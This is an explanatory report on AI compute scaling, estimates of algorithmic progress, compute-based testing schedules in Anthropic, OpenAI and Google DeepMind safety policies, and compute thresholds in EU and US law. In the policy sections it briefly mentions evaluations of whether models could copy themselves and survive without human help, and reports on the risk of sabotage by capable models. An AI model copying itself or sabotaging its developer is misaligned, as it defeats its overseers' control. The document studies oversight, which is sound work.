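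*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, without using data on compute or release dates. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. GPT-5 gained slightly more over GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had gained over GPT-4, even though GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores 2.16, which is also above GPT-4.5. Part of the reasoning models' advantage comes from the compute they use while answering, which no measure of training compute includes.

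Epoch AI explains OpenAI's choice by comparing the returns on pretraining and post-training. It estimates, from limited data, that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold with no loss in performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time, when Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

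These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion that year to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 may therefore have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller. A developer can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's training compute should then include the large model's.

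GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. A forecaster who tracks the largest runs may therefore not be tracking the best models.

Epoch AI expected the pattern to end soon. Developers could scale up post-training with little extra compute because it started from such a small base. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Raising that share tenfold would increase total training compute by about a third, but raising it tenfold again would make reinforcement learning use almost four times as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more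 training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing the prediction requires an estimate of its training compute that includes post-training.

### How fast algorithms improve

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for pretraining itself. An early measurement came from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. More recent estimates for language models are higher and differ widely:

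| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold (2 to 50) with the main method, about 10-fold (2 to 400) with a more direct one |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Pretraining and post-training, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold |
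| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | All training compute | 10-fold (2 to 50), as a best guess |

Some of these estimates measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can reach an existing level of ability with less compute. For each level of a widely used benchmark index, it identified the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far and fitted a line to their compute over time. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of a model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the original's performance with 3 percent of the compute. Catch-up affects how soon many people will have a dangerous ability, but predicting when the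 first model will have it requires the frontier rate.

The data are also poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so each line is based on a handful of models. Even when MIRI used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, the rate was 1.15-fold a year at one level of ability and more than 19,000-fold at another. Grok 3 reached one level about a week before Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. A critic suggested that the result depended on wasteful models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. MIRI removed both, which lowered the weighted average from about 60-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Its overall judgement is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

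The main method of Ho and colleagues has a different weakness. Its first step, estimating how much extra compute improves ability when the algorithms stay the same, relies on just 12 models from three Llama families. The choice of performance target can also change the estimated contribution of algorithms, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out about the AlexNet result. Early models can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly everything.

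Inference compute further complicates the comparison. MIRI scored reasoning models at their highest effort, so some of the measured saving in training compute comes from using more compute at inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without. MIRI considers this a minor problem for catastrophic risks, because a model that can do something dangerous can usually do it cheaply. It cites a study in which language models developed software exploits for about $24 per success. Its critic replied that inference cost still matters for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

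*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the benefit of a better algorithm depends on scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was 6-fold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the total gain from all the innovations in the study exceeds 20,000-fold. The switch to transformers accounts for 72 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data accounts for most of the rest. If this is right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from two innovations whose benefits grew as developers scaled up. However, the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the estimates for 10<sup>23</sup> depend on extending the trend by a factor of 100,000.

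The often-quoted figure of threefold a year therefore has less support than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources for a rate of three- or fourfold a year. One measured pretraining compute, another inferred efficiency from the falling price of using models, and the third was a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

### Effective compute after two years

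Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, so that it reaches 25 times today's level in two years. Effective compute multiplies this by the gain in efficiency over the same period:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over two years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 225-fold |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 2,500-fold |
| 50-fold | 2,500-fold | 62,500-fold |

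The first and last rows show the ends of Epoch AI's 80 percent interval. They differ by a factor of 25 after one year and 625 after two, because an error in the rate compounds. A company that repeated its safety tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute would run three rounds at the rate in the first row and seven at the rate in the last.

The multiplication is doubtful. If better algorithms help mainly at larger scale, part of the measured efficiency gain came from compute growth, and multiplying the two counts that part twice when compute growth slows. The last row may also be unrealistic for frontier models, because the highest estimates come from catch-up. But Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so a forecaster can't just use raw FLOP instead.

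### Whether larger models still gain more

Defenders of compute as a predictor reply that pretraining still works and that a larger pretrained model benefits more from every later step. The first claim has reasonable support. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, leaving little time for algorithms to change. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. It disappointed people because other methods had become cheaper, not because pretraining had stopped helping.

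Some evidence supports the second half too. Khatri and colleagues applied their method to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model that activates 17 billion parameters at a time. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute and had a much higher performance ceiling. Davidson and colleagues also note that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more. On this view, pretraining compute indicates how good a model could become, and GPT-4.5 was a strong base that OpenAI never fully exploited.

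But two models are too few to establish a scaling law, and Scout differs from the smaller model in design and training as well as size. Khatri and colleagues leave for future work a law that links reinforcement learning to pretraining compute and model size. Results can also depend on the model in ways that have little to do with size. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same maths problems, both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A developer might use such curves to predict the results of its own training over the next few months on a familiar kind of problem. An outsider who knows the total FLOP would still need to know how the developer divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and how long the model may reason before answering.

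Even a model's developer can't predict what other people will add to it after release. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million. An improvement costing 1% of that would take $500,000, and one costing 0.01% would take $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve such a model than to train one. They suggest a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures take effect before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous. The size of the buffer depends on how much improvement to expect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used an estimate of threefold improvement a year from post-training, which Epoch AI describes as informal and given without reasoning.

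## Company safety policies that schedule tests by compute

A developer can decide how often to test for dangerous abilities even if it cannot forecast which ones its next model will have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set that frequency partly by compute, and planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown by a fixed factor.

The schedule was part of a broader idea, the "responsible scaling policy", from ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. Under such a policy, a developer states in advance which model abilities its current safeguards can handle, and promises to stop deploying or scaling up beyond that point until the safeguards improve. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, in September 2023.

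Anthropic's chief executive explained the reasoning to governments at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) argued that rapid general improvement was predictable, because available computation was growing eightfold a year, but that the arrival of any specific skill was very hard to predict. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which each new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train stronger ones until it had the matching safeguards. The company would also test for those abilities at regular intervals along what Amodei called the compute scaling curve, to avoid creating them unknowingly. Ganguli and colleagues had drawn the same distinction in 2022, and Anthropic linked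 to their paper and to Kaplan's in the part of the policy that sets out the tests.

### A test every fourfold and a sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on September 19. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet add significant risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

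Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It would track effective compute with a measure such as loss on a test set. The policy therefore depends on a scaling law, because the developer uses the curve fitted to a baseline method to convert a new model's loss into compute. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, going from 10<sup>26</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP lowers the best possible loss by only about 0.014, or less than 1 percent. A developer can measure its own models' loss that precisely on a large test set, but a slight error in the baseline curve could still shift the date of a test by months.

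Models come in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time, so Anthropic saw a risk that a model could pass a dangerous level of ability before anyone noticed. It therefore aimed for tests that would give a warning at the level of ability reached with one-sixth of the effective compute needed for the dangerous level. This sixfold buffer was larger than the interval between tests so that training could continue during evaluation.

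Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run uses its chips at a steady rate and would reach the dangerous level on day 90. In the worst case, a test takes place just before the model is good enough to set off the alarm:

| Day | Effective compute, as a share of the dangerous level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 15 | Just under 1/6 | The model passes a test |
| 15 | 1/6 | From here on, a test would raise the alarm |
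| 60 | 2/3 | The next test, fourfold later, raises the alarm |
| 90 | 1 | The model reaches the dangerous level |

The evaluators have 30 days to finish their work and stop the run. They have this time because the sixfold buffer is 1.5 times the fourfold testing interval. If the buffer had also been fourfold, the alarm could have come on the day the model became dangerous. Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need a test at every twofold increase in compute, which in this example would bring the alarm forward to day 30.

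If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities internally before training, including the chance that it would reach the next level, but only to inform its executives and board.

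To place an alarm sixfold below a dangerous ability, Anthropic has to know which test score corresponds to the danger and how fast that score rises with compute. A scaling law for loss provides neither. Where small models show no sign of an ability, the longest demonstrated forecast covers a 4.3-fold increase in compute. Snell and colleagues made it on a harmless test, more than a year after Anthropic chose its buffer. Using easier tasks as warning signs would help, but Anthropic would still have to know how far ahead of the danger each warning comes.

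### Why Anthropic dropped the buffer

Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy after a year, and its history of the policy's versions lists four shortfalls from that review (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days late. The company had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although the policy's ambiguous text might have required an amendment. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

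Anthropic explained the last of these by saying that it could not make confident predictions about a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected it might need quantitative predictions later. Smooth improvement so far is weak reassurance, since the buffer was meant for cases where abilities do not improve smoothly.

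Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in October 2024 without the buffer. In the changelog, Anthropic calls such a buffer an aspirational goal and says the science of evaluations is not mature enough to predict precisely how large it should be. Instead, evaluators would informally estimate how much further training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next round of testing.

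The new version also reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it. This is a sensible way to handle poor predictions, because uncertainty now leads to stronger safeguards. But Anthropic had just dropped its numerical margin, so nobody outside the company can say what "far enough" means.

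Anthropic also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. The new interval would have been too long for the old sixfold buffer. Anthropic estimated that post-training gains are threefold a year, which is about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. Multiplied by a fourfold rise from pretraining, three months of gains come to 5.3-fold, which fits within that buffer, while six months come to 6.9-fold, which does not.

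### A trigger that Anthropic could not yet measure

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in version 2.0 to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment, but changed what the trigger measured. A *K*-fold increase in effective compute now meant that a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks had improved as much as it would have with *K* times the compute under the baseline method. The company planned to track this on a weighted mix of datasets related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. Performance on such a mix is a better indicator of danger than performance on general text, but it may follow a less regular curve.

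Anthropic called this kind of tracking "an open research question" and said it might replace effective compute with another metric. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, kept both remarks. For post-training improvements, both versions counted six calendar months, because Anthropic had no metric for how much those improvements added.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy cites growth of 4.2-fold a year in training compute and 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency, or almost 12-fold combined. At that rate a fourfold increase takes nearly seven months, so on a steady trend the six-month deadline would arrive before the compute threshold was met. The compute threshold would matter mainly when a new model was a large jump from the last one.

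These versions also used effective compute to limit which models Anthropic could train. Anthropic promised that if it had a model that needed ASL-3 security and could not yet provide that security, it would not train another model of comparable or greater ability, which it defined as one with at least the same effective compute.

### Risk reports in place of a compute interval

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February 2026, sets no compute interval for testing. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its public models and some internal ones, describes its safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk justified. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those already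 covered. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that poses significant additional risks. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic must use its own judgment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps this arrangement. It still uses effective compute in one place, to illustrate when AI has begun to accelerate AI research dangerously. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI abilities were improving, or would soon improve, at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research.

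Effective compute grows by a multiple each year, so doubling the growth rate means squaring that multiple. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year. The 2024 version used a similar rule with a different baseline, multiplying 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training to get 35-fold a year, then squaring that to get roughly 1,000-fold.

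Squaring also magnifies any disagreement about the baseline. A 35-fold baseline is about four times a ninefold one, but its square is about 15 times as large. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, instead of threefold, the baseline in the 2026 example becomes 30-fold and the threshold 900-fold. The baseline must also come from a time when AI contributed little to AI research, which is further in the past every year.

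Anthropic has had to revise this threshold repeatedly. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold refers to a doubling of progress in AI abilities, because readers could have taken it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they merely offset a slowdown from other causes, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

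Judging whether a single model had crossed a threshold also proved hard. In February 2026, shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it reported that confidently ruling out that ability was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

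The new reporting format has not removed the uncertainty about scale. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models, the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If a company reports every few months, such a change could happen between reports.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies adopted the same kind of trigger as Anthropic, but with different numbers. The last column of the table below assumes that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year.

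| Company | Original compute interval | Other trigger | Time between tests at fifteenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold | A major algorithmic breakthrough | About 3 months |
| Anthropic | Fourfold | Three months of post-training gains | About 6 months |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | About 8 months |

The largest interval is three times the smallest, although the companies were worried about similar abilities in similar models. If there were an accepted estimate of how much compute a dangerous ability needs to mature, the three intervals would probably be closer. Anthropic's first policy did not derive its fourfold interval from data. Google DeepMind's policy described its interval as an aim, which made it more tentative than the others.

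OpenAI and Google DeepMind both moved away from the compute interval in 2025, before Anthropic did. OpenAI's April 2025 policy ties testing to what the company plans to deploy, such as a new frontier model or an agent that substantially advances what AI can do. It relies on automated tests that can be run often, followed by closer study where needed. Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy calls for regular tests of its most powerful models and of any model that might represent an exceptional increase in ability. It also sets alert thresholds, which serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old buffer. They are meant to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

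A trigger based on deployment has the advantage that everyone can tell when it applies, but a dangerous model can do harm before release if someone steals it or the company uses it internally. Anthropic's first policy covered that case by requiring tests during training.

### Verification, elicitation and gaps between tests

Outsiders cannot check whether a model's effective compute has grown enough to require a new round of tests. To confirm a fourfold increase, for example, they would need the developer's baseline curve, its test data and the new model's results, and developers publish none of these in full. Anthropic responded in 2024 by promising a third-party review roughly once a year, but limited it to whether the company had followed its own procedures.

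The 2026 versions go further by requiring an external reviewer to examine a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public text leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic also requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in the company and that at least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Reviewers can therefore examine the reasoning more closely than before, but they have less to check it against because the policy no longer contains a figure that a model can be shown to have exceeded.

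Weak elicitation is a more serious problem because it can use up the whole buffer. Some of Anthropic's 2024 tests left out techniques whose benefits Davidson and colleagues have expressed as equivalent increases in training compute. They estimate that step-by-step prompting and picking the best of many solutions are each equivalent to more than a sixfold increase. These estimates come from ordinary benchmarks and may not apply to tests of weapons knowledge, but they show how much leaving out one technique can matter.

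Anthropic replied that there was little risk of its tests substantially understating what a model could do, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Version 2.0 of its policy also required evaluators to test models without safety training, because that training can hide an ability by making a model refuse. Evaluators had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through fine-tuning and agent software, and to allow for improvements that outsiders might make in the months after testing, though Anthropic said the size of such effects was very difficult to estimate.

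Whether an ability can appear and mature between two tests depends on how steeply it improves with compute. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is a fairly encouraging case. OpenAI trained the models on either side of the jump on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 13 times as much compute. A company that tested at every fourfold increase in compute would have run at least one test between them. But this is only one task, and the two models are too far apart to show whether most of the improvement happened within a narrower range of compute.

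A compute schedule works less well when capability gains come from sources other than pretraining compute. For example, a company can train a model to reason for longer without increasing its pretraining compute, in which case a trigger based on the pretrained model's compute never fires. Versions 2.0 and 2.2 of Anthropic's policy addressed this with the six-month clock and by allowing the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, to order a full assessment at any time. Neither measure depends on a scaling law, and the policy would have had to rely on them more as post-training became the main source of progress.

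### Failed predictions and competition

Anthropic's policy became less specific for several reasons, and the company's own explanations make it possible to separate most of them:

| Change | Version | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| No sixfold buffer | 2.0 | Evaluators cannot predict how large it should be |
| Tests at least every six months instead of three | 2.0 | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough ones |
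| A case for safety in place of fixed tests | 2.0 | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| No list of required safeguards for future levels | 3.0 | A list made in advance is too rigid |
| No unconditional promise to pause | 3.0 | A company that pauses alone may leave the world less safe |
| No fourfold trigger | 3.0 | None given separately |

The end of the buffer is the clearest case of failed prediction. Published research supports Anthropic's explanation that the science behind the rule was immature, although a company might be tempted to say the same of an inconvenient rule. Forecasters still have no tested method for determining that a model is a sixfold increase in compute away from a dangerous ability.

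Anthropic changed its promise to pause because of competition. In 2023, it committed to pause whenever its ability to scale outstripped its safeguards, and would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. In 2024, it added a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, this exception had become the basis of the policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and more careful ones could no longer carry out useful research on safety. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if its competitors have all shown strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

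This argument applies however well a company can predict its own models, so better forecasts would not have saved the original promise. Even a developer without rivals would not have known where to place the buffer.

It is harder to tell why Anthropic dropped the fourfold compute trigger. The changelog treats version 3.0 as a single rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement. Failed prediction seems a likelier cause than competition, since a rule about when to test slows a company in a race far less than a promise to stop. Anthropic had also been calling its own measure of compute an open research question for 16 months.

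Since April 2026, the new policy has explicitly stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it considers this appropriate, even where no commitment requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. Amodei's stated reason was that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development.

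## Compute thresholds in law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their compute triggers relative to the last model they had tested. Laws mostly use a fixed number of training operations instead. When a training run passes that number, or the developer learns that it will, the developer takes on legal duties such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities. The best-known figures are 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10<sup>26</sup>, which comes from an October 2023 US executive order and is still used in state law.

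### From a training run to a legal duty

The formula *C* ≈ 6*ND* roughly shows which models these thresholds cover. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, compute is about 120*N*². Training then reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with about 290 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

Developers who want a smaller, cheaper-to-run model can reach the same total by training it longer. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 24 trillion tokens. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that its loss will be only about 0.01 higher than that of the 290-billion-parameter model, though the formula may be less accurate so far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. If the formula is roughly right, a legislator can replace separate limits on model size and data with a single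 limit on compute.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate training compute under the AI Act. The provider, usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, makes the estimate. It can use the formula above or multiply four numbers: how many chips it used, how many seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips achieved half of that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 23 days. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a model that a provider reports in good faith at 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP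 may be above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold.

The Act counts the cumulative compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of training text that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments, the training of reward models and the training of a large model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

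A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since providers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, and to give notice then if the total will exceed the threshold. This warns the regulator before there is a model to test. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training could raise it above the threshold.

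### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider can contest this presumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Heim and Koessler list some of the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the quality of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

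To rebut the presumption, a provider submits, with its notice to the European Commission, arguments that the model is not among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards does not help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. If the Commission accepts the arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

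The provider may support its case with forecasts of its model's benchmark results, "for example based on scaling analyses". This gives downstream scaling laws a small formal role in European law. They are least reliable in this use, because a provider that files before training must extrapolate from smaller models, which may show no sign of an ability that the larger model will have.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the company can't determine or estimate that figure, it uses a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. Few companies will reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1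 percent of pretraining compute and at most about 14 percent, apart from one small robotics model. But a company can change a model substantially without becoming its provider, since InstructGPT's fine-tuning took less than 2 percent and greatly changed the model's usefulness.

The Commission uses a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. It based this threshold on the compute developers typically use to train models with about a billion parameters. It first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it after deciding that some of its examples, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative. It did not use any measurement of what models can do at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The Commission also allows exceptions above and below the threshold. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even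 if it took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. The EU postponed many of the Act's other rules in July 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

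The threshold has been disputed since before it applied. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new vote on the whole Act, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for 2026. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

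### American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest to using compute as the only criterion. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined other criteria, it applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about such training runs, describe how they protected the model's parameters and share the results of red teaming. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three weeks earlier, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) had found no known model above the general threshold, which therefore probably never applied to a finished model.

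California's legislature added a cost condition in its bill SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for more than $10 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, so a run just above the compute threshold could have fallen below the cost threshold. As chips got cheaper, the cost condition would have kept raising the amount of compute a developer could use before the law applied.

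To account for better algorithms, an earlier draft of the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. This was in effect a threshold on effective compute, with 2024 as the baseline year. The legislature dropped this provision from the final text. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks.

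A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Every developer of a model above the threshold has some reporting duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a detailed safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, in the version its legislature passed in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. Later amendments brought it close to the California law and gave it the same revenue test.

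| Rule | Compute line | What compute is joined to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological data | Nothing | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Capability, which can rebut or replace the compute test | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
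| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### How many models are above the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that threshold, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. Most of these counts rest on outside estimates.

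The number grows because compute keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10<sup>25</sup> operations cost about $7 million in 2024, using an optimistic rental price, and cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, the same run would cost about $3.5 million in 2026 and $700,000 around 2031. The largest possible runs are also growing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a projection that a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP will be possible by 2030, which is 20,000 times the EU's threshold. A regulator that kept its threshold unchanged would by then be receiving notices from companies that are not frontier developers.

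### Compute as a first filter

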